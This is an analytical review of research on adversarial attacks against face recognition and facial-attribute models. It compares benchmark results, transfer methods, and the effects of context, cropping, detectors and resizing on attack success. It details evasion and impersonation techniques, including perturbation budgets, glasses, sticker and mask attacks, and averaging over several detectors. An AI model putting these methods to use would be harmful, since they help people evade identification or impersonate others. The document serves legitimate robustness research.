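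Training a program on one collection of pictures and testing it on another can expose this kind of bias. In a separate paper on object recognition, Shamir describes such experiments, which found bias when the training and test pictures came from the same collection. The method only works for categories that several collections share, such as cars and cows. It also cannot separate the effect of backgrounds from other differences between collections, such as the cameras or camera angles.

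A background can be good evidence of what an object is. Cows stand in fields more often than in kitchens, so a classifier that uses grass as evidence will often be right outside the test too. A wall helps identify a person only if that person is repeatedly photographed in front of it. Cropping therefore reduces a face system's accuracy less than an object classifier's, at least when the photographs come from different places and times.

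### Photo albums and hidden heads

In photo albums, context can identify people through their clothing as well as through camera artifacts. A wedding guest wears the same outfit in dozens of pictures, so a friend who knows the outfit can recognize the guest from behind. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) studied whether people in such albums could protect their privacy by hiding their heads.

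The researchers used about 40,000 Flickr photographs of 2,000 people. They gave their system the location of each head. It extracted 17 sets of features from the head, the body and the scene, and learned to recognise each person from about ten named examples. The researchers also retrained the system's networks on pictures with hidden heads to prepare it for such images.

They compared two situations. In one, the named examples could come from the same event as the new picture, so the person often wore the same clothes. In the other, the examples came from different days. The following results are for a version of the system that looked at each appearance separately:

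| Head in the pictures | Same event | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Blacking out the head barely protected people when the photos came from the same event, because their clothes and surroundings still identified them. It worked much better when the photos came from different days. Blurring offered less protection, partly because the system could learn from blurred examples. Without that retraining, its accuracy on blurred heads across different days was 23.5% instead of 28.8%.

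The full system could also compare people across photographs within an album. If someone with a blacked-out head seemed to match someone whose face was visible in another picture, the system could use the visible face to identify both. When a person hid their head in only one photograph and all the named examples came from other days, linking the pictures raised accuracy on the hidden one from 15% to 39%. Linking them helped little when the person had blacked out every head.

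On a separate test set, hiding every head reduced the full system's accuracy from 86.4% to 71.3% at the same event, and from 51.1% to 23.9% across different days. Even 23.9% was 12 times the accuracy of random guessing. Oh and colleagues advise people who want privacy to make sure nobody has tagged them at the same event, which protects them better than blacking out their heads in every picture from it.

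The scene can matter even when the whole person is visible. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017), from the same research group, includes a photograph of a surfer in such an unusual pose that the head and body weren't enough to identify them.

These results don't show exactly what a face recognition system loses by cropping. Hiding the head removes the hair and ears as well as the face, while the clothes and background remain. The system also always chose from a fixed list of people, so the results don't show whether it could recognise that someone was a stranger. Newer networks might recognise people from their bodies more accurately than this 2016 technology, so these figures are not necessarily the limit of what a program can do.

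### Context as evidence and as a target

Context can make a system harder or easier to fool, depending on what the attacker controls. Suppose a system adds a face score to a context score and reports a match if the total is above zero. Matching clothes and surroundings add 2 points, and mismatched ones subtract 2.

Without context, a dodger has to bring the face evidence below 0. If the clothes and surroundings still match, as when people black out their heads but keep the same outfit, the context adds 2 points and the dodger has to bring the face evidence below −2. An impersonator in the wrong clothes needs face evidence above 2 instead of above 0, but one who copies the victim's clothes and surroundings needs face evidence above only −2.

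Matching clothes and backgrounds can also harm people who aren't attacking the system. Two colleagues photographed in the same uniform and office would be easier to confuse. Cropping prevents this, but it also removes evidence that could have exposed someone trying to avoid recognition or an impersonator whose clothes don't match the target's. Context can also help reveal that someone is holding a printed face up to the camera.

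Attackers have more options against a whole-image classifier, because they can alter the background without touching the object. Godfrey and colleagues' results suggest that controlling the 95% of a photograph around a face is nearly as effective as controlling all of it, unless the network has learned to ignore backgrounds.

The experiments that hid faces or backgrounds measured how much people or programs relied on each part. None searched for the small change that would do the most damage, so they cannot settle how easily an attacker could exploit either part. How much a model relies on a part can be very different from how vulnerable it is to changes there. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. An evenly grey patch of wall covers 1,000 pixel values, half with a weight of +0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01. Their contributions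 cancel out, so painting the patch black does not change the output, and an experimenter would conclude that the model ignores the wall.

An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise every wall value with a positive weight and lower every one with a negative weight. This shifts the output by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.031, or 0.31. Suppose the face has ten white pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1. Painting them black lowers the output by 1, so the model relies on them. But the same attack can shift their contribution by only 0.03, a tenth of the shift it produced through the wall.

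## Digital attacks on faces that are already cropped

Researchers who search for the small changes that most damage face recognition usually run the face detector once, save the aligned crop and then alter its pixels. No later step can shift, resize or compress the altered image, so the attacker controls exactly what the model receives. The results describe the recognition model alone, and a complete system may behave differently.

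### How small a change is enough

Yang and colleagues tested fifteen models that had not been trained to resist attack. Four were public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The other eleven varied the network's architecture or its loss function, the formula that training minimises. The researchers attacked pairs of 112×112-pixel face crops from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

For each pair, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget that worked, and they reported the median for each model, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. With the basic iterative method and full access to the model, the medians ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 brightness levels (on the 0–255 scale) for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. The usual budget of 8 is therefore about four to ten times these medians. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so the smallest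 of these changes might be lost when the image is saved.

The single-step attack, FGSM, needed larger changes to the image. Its median for dodging ArcFace was 1.97 brightness levels instead of 1.53, and for a model based on ResNet50, a common residual network, it was 2.64 instead of 1.59. A linear approximation of the network thus becomes noticeably inaccurate within one or two brightness levels.

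In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, impersonation took a smaller median change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen models, all except FaceNet. They nevertheless conclude that impersonation is harder. The white-box result may be due to their thresholds, which they chose for accuracy on the benchmark. A stricter threshold, such as a border gate's, would make dodging easier. Their conclusion fits attacks without access to the model better, as later results from Tong and colleagues also suggest.

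### Architecture, loss and accuracy

Two groups of models in the benchmark allow a cleaner comparison than the full fifteen. Seven of the models that Yang and colleagues trained themselves share the LMCL loss function but have different architectures. Five share the IResNet50 architecture but have different loss functions. One model belongs to both groups. The last two columns give the median budget for the basic iterative method, in brightness levels.

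| Architecture | Loss | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | LMCL | 1.2 | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | LMCL | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | LMCL | 1.8 | 99.2% | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| MobileNetV2 | LMCL | 2.9 | 99.3% | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet | LMCL | 3.8 | 99.4% | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50 | LMCL | 40.3 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
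| IResNet50 | LMCL | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| IResNet50 | ArcFace | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | Softmax | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet50 | A-Softmax | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 43.6 | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the loss function, and that larger networks resist attack better. The table supports the first conclusion for dodging, where changing the architecture moves the median by a factor of 1.5 (from 1.17 to 1.78) and changing the loss function moves it by a factor of 1.3 (from 1.41 to 1.78). For impersonation, the loss function has the larger effect, a factor of slightly more than 1.5 compared with 1.4 for architecture.

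Even the smaller factor for dodging may have little to do with the loss. According to the benchmark's appendix, LMCL and AM-Softmax are the same formula, yet the IResNet50 models trained with them have medians of 1.78 and 1.41, the highest and lowest for that architecture. Something else in the training must have caused the gap, perhaps the formula's settings. Because each row covers only one trained model, we can't tell how much of the other differences would reappear after retraining.

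A model's size doesn't reliably predict its robustness either. MobileFaceNet has the fewest parameters, but dodging it took a larger change than dodging the public FaceNet and SphereFace models, which have more than twenty times as many.

Across the fifteen models, the more accurate ones were slightly more robust to dodging. The correlation between accuracy and the median budget is about 0.7 for dodging and 0.3 for impersonation. This makes the role of accuracy less clear-cut than Yang and colleagues suggest when they write that the most accurate methods, such as ArcFace and CosFace, don't substantially improve robustness. But the medians span less than one brightness level, and all of them are far below the usual budget. An operator who picked the most accurate model would gain almost no protection from an attacker with full access.

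Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on ImageNet classifiers, which found that more accurate networks tend to be easier to attack. This is their main direct comparison between face models and whole-image classifiers, but it compares trends in two groups of networks that differ in data, task and range of accuracy. All the face models scored between 98.2% and 99.7%, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness would be hard to detect.

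### Carrying an attack from one face model to another

Yang and colleagues tested transfer attacks by using each of the fifteen models in turn as the substitute and trying the altered images on the others. Each attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8. Images transferred best between models with similar architectures or similar losses, and small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool. Attacks computed on FaceNet, which has an unusual architecture and a triplet loss, transferred worst.

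The researchers also examined why attacks might transfer less easily between face models than between classifiers. They drew attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Normally trained classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of an object, so a perturbation made for one classifier often disrupts another. The face models' maps differed even for the same face, so a perturbation concentrated on the region that most affects one model may miss the region that most affects another.

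Their remedy, the landmark-guided cutout attack (LGC), hides parts of the face while computing the gradient. At each step the program picks four facial landmarks at random and blacks out a square of 7×7 pixels around each. It then applies the momentum method to the masked face:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ d(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r) / ‖∇ₓ d(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r)‖₁

Mₜ is a grid of ones with zeros in the four squares, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. The squares cover only 1.6% of the crop and don't appear in the finished picture. Each step hides a different part of the eyes, nose or mouth, so the attack's changes have to work without that part, and they spread across more of the face.

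LGC transferred better than the plain, iterated and momentum attacks, and better than a version that hid a random patch of the same total area. It also improved two other transfer methods when combined with them. It transferred less well when the squares were too large or too numerous. The advantage over random patches supports the idea that landmarks matter, but the attention maps only illustrate it. Testing whether face models differ from one another more than classifiers do would require the same measurement on both.

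### Glasses, stickers, masks and what the attacker knows

Tong and colleagues tested fewer models than Yang and colleagues but more kinds of attacker. Their framework, FACESEC, covers five systems: VGGFace, an older network from the University of Oxford; FaceNet; and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. It includes four kinds of perturbation:

- All-over noise changes every pixel value by up to 8 levels. The attack is PGD with 40 steps.
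- Glasses allow any colour at all, but only within the outline of a spectacle frame.
- Stickers also allow any colour, on the cheeks and forehead. They cover about 20% of the image.
- Masks carry a grid of 16×8 coloured blocks, which the program stretches over the lower face and bends to fit.

The last three are digital versions of physically realizable attacks, so nobody printed or wore anything. The mask is much coarser than the others. Its 128 blocks give the attacker only 384 numbers to choose, compared with about 150,000 for all-over noise on FACESEC's 224×224-pixel images. A cloth mask couldn't reproduce finer detail.

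For the closed-set tests, Tong and colleagues took 100 people from a large face collection, with 150 training photographs of each, and attacked one further photograph per person. An attack succeeded if the system gave any other name. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates for dodging across the five systems.

| Perturbation | Attacker knows nothing | Training data only | Architecture only | Both |
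|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-over noise | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Glasses | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
| Stickers | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
| Mask | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

Attackers with full knowledge of the system almost always succeeded. When the attacker didn't know the architecture, noise across the whole image still succeeded at least 40% of the time on every system, while stickers never succeeded more than 6% of the time. Tong and colleagues conclude that an operator should worry more about revealing the architecture than the training data. On FaceNet, stickers succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data.

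That contrast may be overstated. Tong and colleagues built each closed-set system by adding a final layer with 100 outputs to a public open-set model. If they built the attacker's substitutes the same way, then an attacker who "knew the architecture" also started from the same weights as the target. A test with separately trained models is better evidence. All-over noise computed on one FaceNet model fooled another FaceNet model trained on different photographs 94% of the time. Attacks between the ArcFace versions, which were trained on the same data, succeeded only about half the time.

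The attacker in the "Knows nothing" column still had different photographs of the same 100 people, which a stranger might not have. The attacker also targeted four substitute models at once and used momentum. Both techniques made all-over noise much more effective. In a related test where the attacker knew the training data, the noise's success rate against the 50-layer ArcFace rose from 35% with one substitute and no momentum to 90% with both techniques. They made almost no difference for stickers. The low sticker figures therefore show only what these transfer methods could do in 2021, and a better method might raise them.

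Impersonation was much harder without knowledge of the target model. All-over noise produced the chosen name in 11–23% of closed-set cases, and glasses, stickers and masks did so in no more than 2%. With full knowledge of the model, the worn items succeeded in 50–100% of cases.

### Does matching make a system easier to attack than labelling?

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems, which match faces by distance, are more vulnerable than closed-set ones, which assign labels. FACESEC is useful for this question because both kinds of system receive face crops and start from the same networks. Only the decision should differ. The main evidence is dodging by an attacker who knows nothing about the target:

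| Perturbation | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-over noise | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The claim that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones holds for all the attacks a person could wear, but not for noise added across the whole image, which worked better against the closed-set version of both models. When the attacker has full knowledge of the system, nearly all attacks succeed against both kinds, so those results don't show which is more vulnerable. A smaller attack budget might have revealed a difference.

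A second test mostly supports the claim. It required one perturbation to work on a whole batch of faces, as an attacker would need in order to sell the same pattern of glasses to many people. The program improved the perturbation for whichever face in the batch was hardest to attack. With 20 faces per batch and full knowledge of the model, the open-set system was more vulnerable in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and perturbation. On the 101-layer ArcFace, shared glasses succeeded 65% of the time against the open-set version and 2% against the closed-set one. FaceNet was again an exception for all-over noise. With only five faces per batch, the attack succeeded every time on its closed-set version and 2% of the time on its open-set version.

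These differences can't all come from the decision rule, because much else changed too. The closed-set systems were trained on 150 photographs of each person they had to recognise. The open-set systems had one stored photograph of each person and used different people from a different collection. Their strict threshold, set for a false-accept rate of 0.1%, also makes dodging easier. Dodging a closed-set system succeeds only if another of its 100 people scores higher than the correct one.

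Unlike noise, worn items also hide part of the face, which lowers the similarity between two photographs whatever pattern the item carries. A closed-set system may still pick the right name from what remains visible, as long as no other name scores higher, but an open-set system may reject the match. The success rates from Tong and colleagues don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the face.

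An older experiment suggests that covering part of the face can account for much of an attack's effect. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) altered a random half of the photographs in two collections without computing any gradient. At a false-accept rate of 1%, VGG-Face accepted 78.4% of genuine pairs in a collection called MEDS. Drawing a black band across the eyes reduced this to 10.9%. On a harder collection, PaSC, scattered thin black lines cut the rate from 54.3% to 3.2%. Current models are better at recognizing partly covered faces, but a fair test of adversarial glasses would still need plain glasses of the same shape for comparison.

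In tests by Tong and colleagues, open-set systems failed more often when something covered part of the face. This supports a narrower claim than the one they make. It remains unclear whether matching itself makes a model more sensitive to small changes.

### Fixed labels on face crops

Other experiments use cropped faces but don't test recognition. In 2016 and 2018, researchers at the University of Colorado attacked networks that answer yes-or-no questions about a face, such as whether the person is smiling, has a beard or wears lipstick. Each network computes a score from one face, rather than comparing two, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The attacks therefore show how networks with fixed labels respond to altered face crops.

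In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) used aligned crops of 178×218 pixels from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They trained a separate network for each attribute and also studied a single network that predicts all 40. Their attack, the fast flipping attribute method, pushes the score for the chosen attribute towards zero, where the predicted label changes. Unlike FGSM, it uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign.

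The researchers didn't set a limit on each pixel value. They accepted an altered image if it scored at least 0.95 on a measure of visual similarity, which first lines up the two pictures and then compares their structure. Of the attributes that the networks had judged correctly in 1,000 photographs, the attack flipped this many within the limit:

| Networks | One gradient | Repeated small steps |
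|---|---|---|
| 40 separate networks, Euclidean loss | 36.6% | 59.7% |
| 40 separate networks, softmax loss | 57.2% | 78.4% |
| One network for all 40 attributes | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Face crops are open to attack even when the model only chooses between two labels and doesn't match faces. The loss function also changed the result considerably here. The single network was slightly more accurate than the separate ones with Euclidean loss, but it was easier to attack.

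Some attributes at first seemed immune to attack. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, could change the answer for "big nose" or "young" on most photographs, but never for "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace". They found this surprising, because every network tested until then had been easy to fool unless its training included attacked images. Two years later, attacks on the single network for all 40 attributes succeeded for almost every attribute. That network received the same crops, so cropping can't have protected the first networks.

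An attack on one attribute also rarely worked on a separate network that classified another. Only 26% of the images altered to flip "goatee" also flipped "no beard", although the two are nearly opposites. The figure was above 70% in the single network, where the attributes share most of their computation. As with the recognition models, perturbations transfer best when the networks have the most in common.

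These experiments can't show how large the effect of cropping is, because the researchers never trained the same networks on the uncropped photographs, and their similarity score can't easily be converted into the brightness levels that Yang and colleagues used.

### Newer attacks and newer models

The scores from RobFR, FACESEC and the attribute experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and both attacks and recognition models have changed since. High accuracy still doesn't make a model robust. *StyleAT* (2026) reports tests on seven undefended recognition models, all more than 99% accurate on ordinary photographs. Their accuracy fell under two semantic attacks, which alter how the face looks instead of adding faint noise, and it fell further as the permitted change grew.

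How these models rank depends on the kind of change tested. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, compared nine systems under eight kinds of change, including noise, glasses, masks, lighting, age and pose. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses. Yang and colleagues tested only noise spread across the whole image, so their ranking of architectures may not apply to sticker attacks.

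Zhang and Sun also showed how far transfer can replace a fresh attack. They computed large numbers of altered images on one model, then chose between 1,251 and 3,360 for each kind of change so that failure rates across five systems would match those under PGD. On systems they had held back, the average correlation with PGD was 0.95. A high correlation is easier to reach with so few systems, but the result does suggest that current models share many weaknesses.

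Recent attack papers focus on transfer to a model the attacker can't inspect. *Adv-TGD* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on three models and tests it on a fourth. The four are IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace, and *DiffAttack* (2026) reports strong transfer to three of them. Yang and colleagues' benchmark already included FaceNet, MobileFace and an ArcFace model with the IRSE50 architecture. Higher scores on these targets show that attacks have improved, but provide little evidence about the robustness of recognition models designed since.

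Some unaltered photographs already count as successful impersonations, and their rate is a useful baseline for attack success rates. In the tests that *Adv-TGD* reports, this baseline averaged 4.3% and ranged from 0.8% to 13.6%, depending on the model and the collection. The highest figure was for MobileFace, so an attack success rate of 20% on that model would mean less than the same rate on FaceNet. The threshold matters too, because a looser one lets more unaltered photographs pass. *DiffAttack* uses a false-accept rate of 1%, ten times the rate that Frontex recommends for border gates.

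An attack can succeed more often on one model than another largely because the models differ in how similar they rate two people before the attack. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that an adversarial patch achieved impersonation in 54% of trials on a ResNet50 model and 27% on FaceNet. Before the attack, the ResNet50 model gave the attacker and the target an average similarity of 66%, compared with 18% for FaceNet. The patch raised similarity by only 11 points on the ResNet50 model, compared with 30 points on FaceNet.

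Transfer doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a patch optimised on ArcFace caused more errors on FaceNet than on ArcFace.

### What a fair comparison with whole-image classifiers would need

On cropped faces, Yang and colleagues attacked matching, Rozsa and colleagues attacked labelling, and Tong and colleagues attacked both. None of them compared attacks on face crops with attacks on the original photographs, using the same architecture and attack budget. Their results show that models can still be attacked when faces are cropped, but not whether cropping makes the models more robust.

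A matched comparison would start from one set of photographs of the same people. Simply feeding the model the crop in one test and the whole photograph in the other would change several things at once. Take a face 300 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,600×1,200 pixels. If the whole photograph has to fit the width of a 112-pixel crop, the face shrinks to 21 pixels and may become unrecognisable. If the face stays 112 pixels wide, the photograph has about 21 times as many values as the crop. By the argument of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, that alone could make the network about 4.6 times more vulnerable, whatever the background contains. Four versions of the input would separate these effects:

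| Version | Input size | Width of face | Context visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face crop | 112×112 | 112 pixels | No |
| Whole photograph, shrunk | 112×84 | 21 pixels | Yes |
| Whole photograph, face at full scale | 597×448 | 112 pixels | Yes |
| Face crop on a blank background | 597×448 | 112 pixels | No |

The last two versions differ only in context, so comparing them would isolate its effect. Comparing the first with the last would show how much the larger input matters. The attacker should also try changing only the face, only the surroundings, and then both.

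The researchers would have to train the same architecture on each version, once with labels and once for matching. To make the results comparable, both models could choose among the same 100 people, with the matching model returning the nearest stored face without applying a threshold. A second test could add the threshold to measure its effect separately. Each model would need several training runs, because two IResNet50 models with the same loss formula differed as much as any in Yang and colleagues' comparison of losses.

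The test photographs should come from different days and places than the training photographs. Otherwise the whole-photograph models could recognise people by their clothes or a wall, as Shamir's and Oh and colleagues' programs did, and the attack would measure how weak that shortcut is. The researchers should also report the success rate over a range of budgets, starting well below one brightness level. At the usual budget of 8, an attacker with full knowledge defeats almost every undefended model, so any difference between crops and whole photographs would disappear.

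## Experiments that change how the face is cropped and aligned

Experiments on saved crops skip the steps that produce the crop, such as face detection and resizing. Croft and colleagues included these steps and varied the face detector and the resizing method. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, compared whole photographs with aligned crops. Both groups mainly studied dodging attacks.

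### Changing the face detector

Croft and colleagues ran three dodging attacks on each of 3,000 portraits of 300 celebrities from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 1024×1024-pixel images. One was the momentum method, MIM. Another was LowKey, which Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) introduced as a privacy tool in the paper *LowKey*. It moves the embedding away from the original while limiting the visible change. The third, TIP-IM, from *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020), also pulls the embedding towards other people's faces, and randomly rotates and distorts the picture at each step.

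The attacker and the system always used the same ArcFace model, so only the front end could differ. The researchers computed each attack on one detector's crops and tested it on crops from seven detectors. When the attacker and the system used the same detector, 99–100% of attacks succeeded. The table shows the success rates against a system that crops with OpenCV's detector.

| Attacker's detector | LowKey | MIM | TIP-IM |
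|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 67% | 70% | 84% |
| MTCNN | 66% | 69% | 84% |
| RetinaFace | 64% | 68% | 86% |
| Dlib | 23% | 32% | 56% |
| MediaPipe | 22% | 32% | 54% |
| CenterFace | 22% | 31% | 51% |

TIP-IM handled unfamiliar crops best. Its random distortions may have helped, but it could also change each pixel by up to 12 brightness levels, while the other two methods were limited to 8.

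OpenCV is the extreme case. LowKey images made on OpenCV crops still succeeded 97% of the time on Dlib crops, but those made on Dlib crops succeeded only 23% of the time on OpenCV crops. Some of this asymmetry comes from the match thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each detector at a false-accept rate of 5%. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.39 on OpenCV crops and 0.56 on Dlib crops. Lower similarity should make dodging easier, yet the attack succeeded 66% of the time on OpenCV crops and 96% on Dlib crops, so the similarity needed for a match must be much higher with Dlib. Comparing attacks on one system, as the table does, avoids this problem.

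The researchers measured how similar two crops were by dividing the area their boxes share by the total area they cover. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace produce similar boxes, while CenterFace's and Dlib's differ most from the rest. Attacks made on CenterFace crops tended to be weaker when the overlap was smaller, but overlap explained only 15% of the variation (R² = 0.15).

A single overlap figure does not show whether two boxes differ in size or in position. If one box sits inside another and is 10% narrower and shorter, the overlap is 81%. Two boxes of equal size have the same overlap if one is shifted sideways by about 10% of its width. The smaller box makes the face larger in the finished crop, whereas the sideways shift only moves it. Croft and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

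### When the perturbation moves the crop

In the main tests, the system cropped the altered picture using the box that the detector had found in the original. A real system would run its detector on the altered picture. When the researchers did this, using MTCNN for both pictures, the two boxes overlapped by only 93–94% on average. For boxes of equal size, that overlap corresponds to a sideways shift of about 4 pixels in a 112-pixel crop.

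The shift weakened two of the attacks. The average similarity between the original and altered faces rose from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for MIM, but barely changed for TIP-IM. The altered pixels moved the crop, which is the indirect route from the chain rule, and the perturbation no longer lined up with it. This happened even though the attacks were not designed to disturb the detector. Similarities of zero or below would still normally count as a mismatch, so most of the attacks would probably still succeed, though Croft and colleagues give no success rates for this test.

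The strength of their perturbations is uncertain. The researchers report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 60 brightness levels per pixel value. Budgets of 8 and 12 would not allow changes that large, so either the budgets or the quality figure must be wrong, or they use different scales. This matters because a stronger perturbation can lose more of its effect and still succeed. The researchers expect success to drop more under a tighter noise limit.

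### Does the resizing method matter?

Croft and colleagues also tried four ways of shrinking the crop, always using MTCNN as the detector. They conclude that the choice has little effect. Their LowKey results support this, but their MIM results include a large exception. The table gives the average similarity between the original and altered faces, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attacker's method | System: nearest-neighbour | System: bilinear | System: bicubic | System: area |
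|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bilinear | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Bicubic | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Area | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The system's choice of resizing method hardly matters, since the values along each row are close. The attacker's choice has a large effect. MIM did almost nothing when computed through nearest-neighbour resizing, and TIP-IM became weaker, with similarities of 0.25–0.29 instead of about 0. The paper says that the choice of method did not affect success rates, which is hard to reconcile with MIM's similarity of 0.99.

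Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one source pixel for each pixel of the crop and ignores the rest. If the face is 600 pixels wide, the crop uses about one pixel in 29. An attacker who computes gradients through this resizing changes only those pixels, and a system that averages neighbouring pixels dilutes the changes. That could explain the values of 0.99. It doesn't explain the 0.87, because there the system uses exactly the pixels that the attacker changed. LowKey reached −0.55 under the same conditions, so something probably went wrong in that MIM run.

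### Computing an attack over several crops

An attacker who doesn't know which face detector a system uses can prepare for several. At each step of the attack, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of the picture. Five used crops from randomly chosen detectors, and four used random sizes and resizing methods. They compared this with the ordinary attacks, computed only on MTCNN crops.

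Against OpenCV crops, success rates rose from 66% to 90% for LowKey, from 69% to 89% for MIM and from 84% to 90% for TIP-IM. Preparing for many crops made LowKey and MIM weaker on MTCNN crops, but they still succeeded every time. The attacker drew from the same seven detectors that the researchers used for testing, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works against a detector outside that set.

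Croft and colleagues also skipped alignment and only cropped each image to the detector's box. The faces in their dataset were already in standard positions.

### What earlier privacy research gave the model

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen attacks from 2021 to 2026 were tested. They read the released code where they could, but three of the methods came without an evaluation script. Only TIP-IM detected and aligned the face during testing. Four methods cropped the image to a detector's box, and seven resized the whole image to the model's input size. One of those seven used a collection of images that were already aligned. The paper for the remaining method didn't describe its preprocessing.

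A face model would rarely receive a whole photograph in use. Differences between tests also make published scores hard to compare. Two papers report results for the makeup-based attack AMT-GAN on the same collection and with the same stated thresholds, but one gives a success rate of 77.0% on IRSE50 and the other gives 53.3%.

Parlayıcı and colleagues altered 1,000 portraits from the FFHQ face dataset at 256×256 pixels. They used the same four standard models as *Adv-TGD*, computing each attack on three and testing it on the fourth. They scored each altered image twice, once after resizing the whole portrait and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They set a separate threshold for each preprocessing method, at a false-accept rate of 1%.

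MIM's dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, a loss of 30.5 points before rounding. The "allocation attack", from the researchers' earlier work, uses a network to decide how much to change each pixel, and mostly changes the face. Its success fell by only 6.9 points, from 92.9% to 86.0%, but it had less room to show a loss because it started near 100%.

The drop also appears when the system compares the altered picture with other photographs of the same person, as it would with a real gallery. In a test on 142 celebrities, MIM lost 27.5 points when the reference was another photograph and 37.5 points when it was the unaltered original.

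### Measuring the loss without a threshold

The drop in an attack's success rate can understate how much the attack has weakened. If an attack rarely works, its success rate can't fall much, and if it works by a wide margin, it can become much weaker and still succeed. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by running MIM with budgets from 8 to 32 brightness levels. The success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points at the smallest budget, 22.2 points at a budget of 16 and 5.2 points at the largest.

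They therefore looked at how far each picture lies from the match threshold. Let τ be the cosine similarity needed for a match and c the similarity between the altered photograph and the original. A dodger succeeds when the margin

m = τ − c

is positive. Write "whole" for the resized photograph and "crop" for the aligned crop. Switching from one to the other changes the margin by

m_crop − m_whole = (τ_crop − τ_whole) − (c_crop − c_whole).

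Some of this change has nothing to do with the attack. An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under both front ends, so its margin changes by τ_crop − τ_whole. Subtracting that leaves

Δcos = c_whole − c_crop,

and the thresholds have disappeared. A negative value means that the altered photograph looks more like the original after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstated the protection.

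Suppose the thresholds are 0.205 for whole photographs and 0.182 for crops, and an altered picture has a similarity of 0.15 when whole and 0.30 when cropped. The margin falls from 0.055 to −0.118, a change of −0.173. The difference in thresholds accounts for −0.023 of this change, which leaves Δcos = −0.15.

MIM's Δcos stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 across the six budgets, so the front end had much the same effect at each one. As the researchers acknowledge, Δcos is only a difference between two similarities, and it doesn't measure whether the system will recognise a user. It also varies between models. For MobileFace, a standard model, it often moved in the opposite direction to the others, and the researchers can explain only part of that.

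### Why the same perturbation stops working

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the realistic front end one step at a time, using 300 portraits. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed at each step.

| Step added | Allocation attack | MIM |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the perturbation outside the crop area | −0.4 | −4.7 |
| Resample the crop area to the model's input size | −9.5 | −26.6 |
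| Rotate the face upright | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Find the landmarks in the altered picture | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Total | −6.6 | −30.9 |

The researchers conclude that resampling causes the loss and cropping does not, which is true only if "cropping" means discarding the perturbation around the face. The face gets larger in the model's input because the system crops the portrait and resizes the crop to the same 112 pixels, so the resampling loss also results from cropping. Adding the two rows gives a loss of 9.9 points for the allocation attack and 31.3 for MIM. The split between steps could also change if the steps were added in another order, and the researchers reset the threshold each time.

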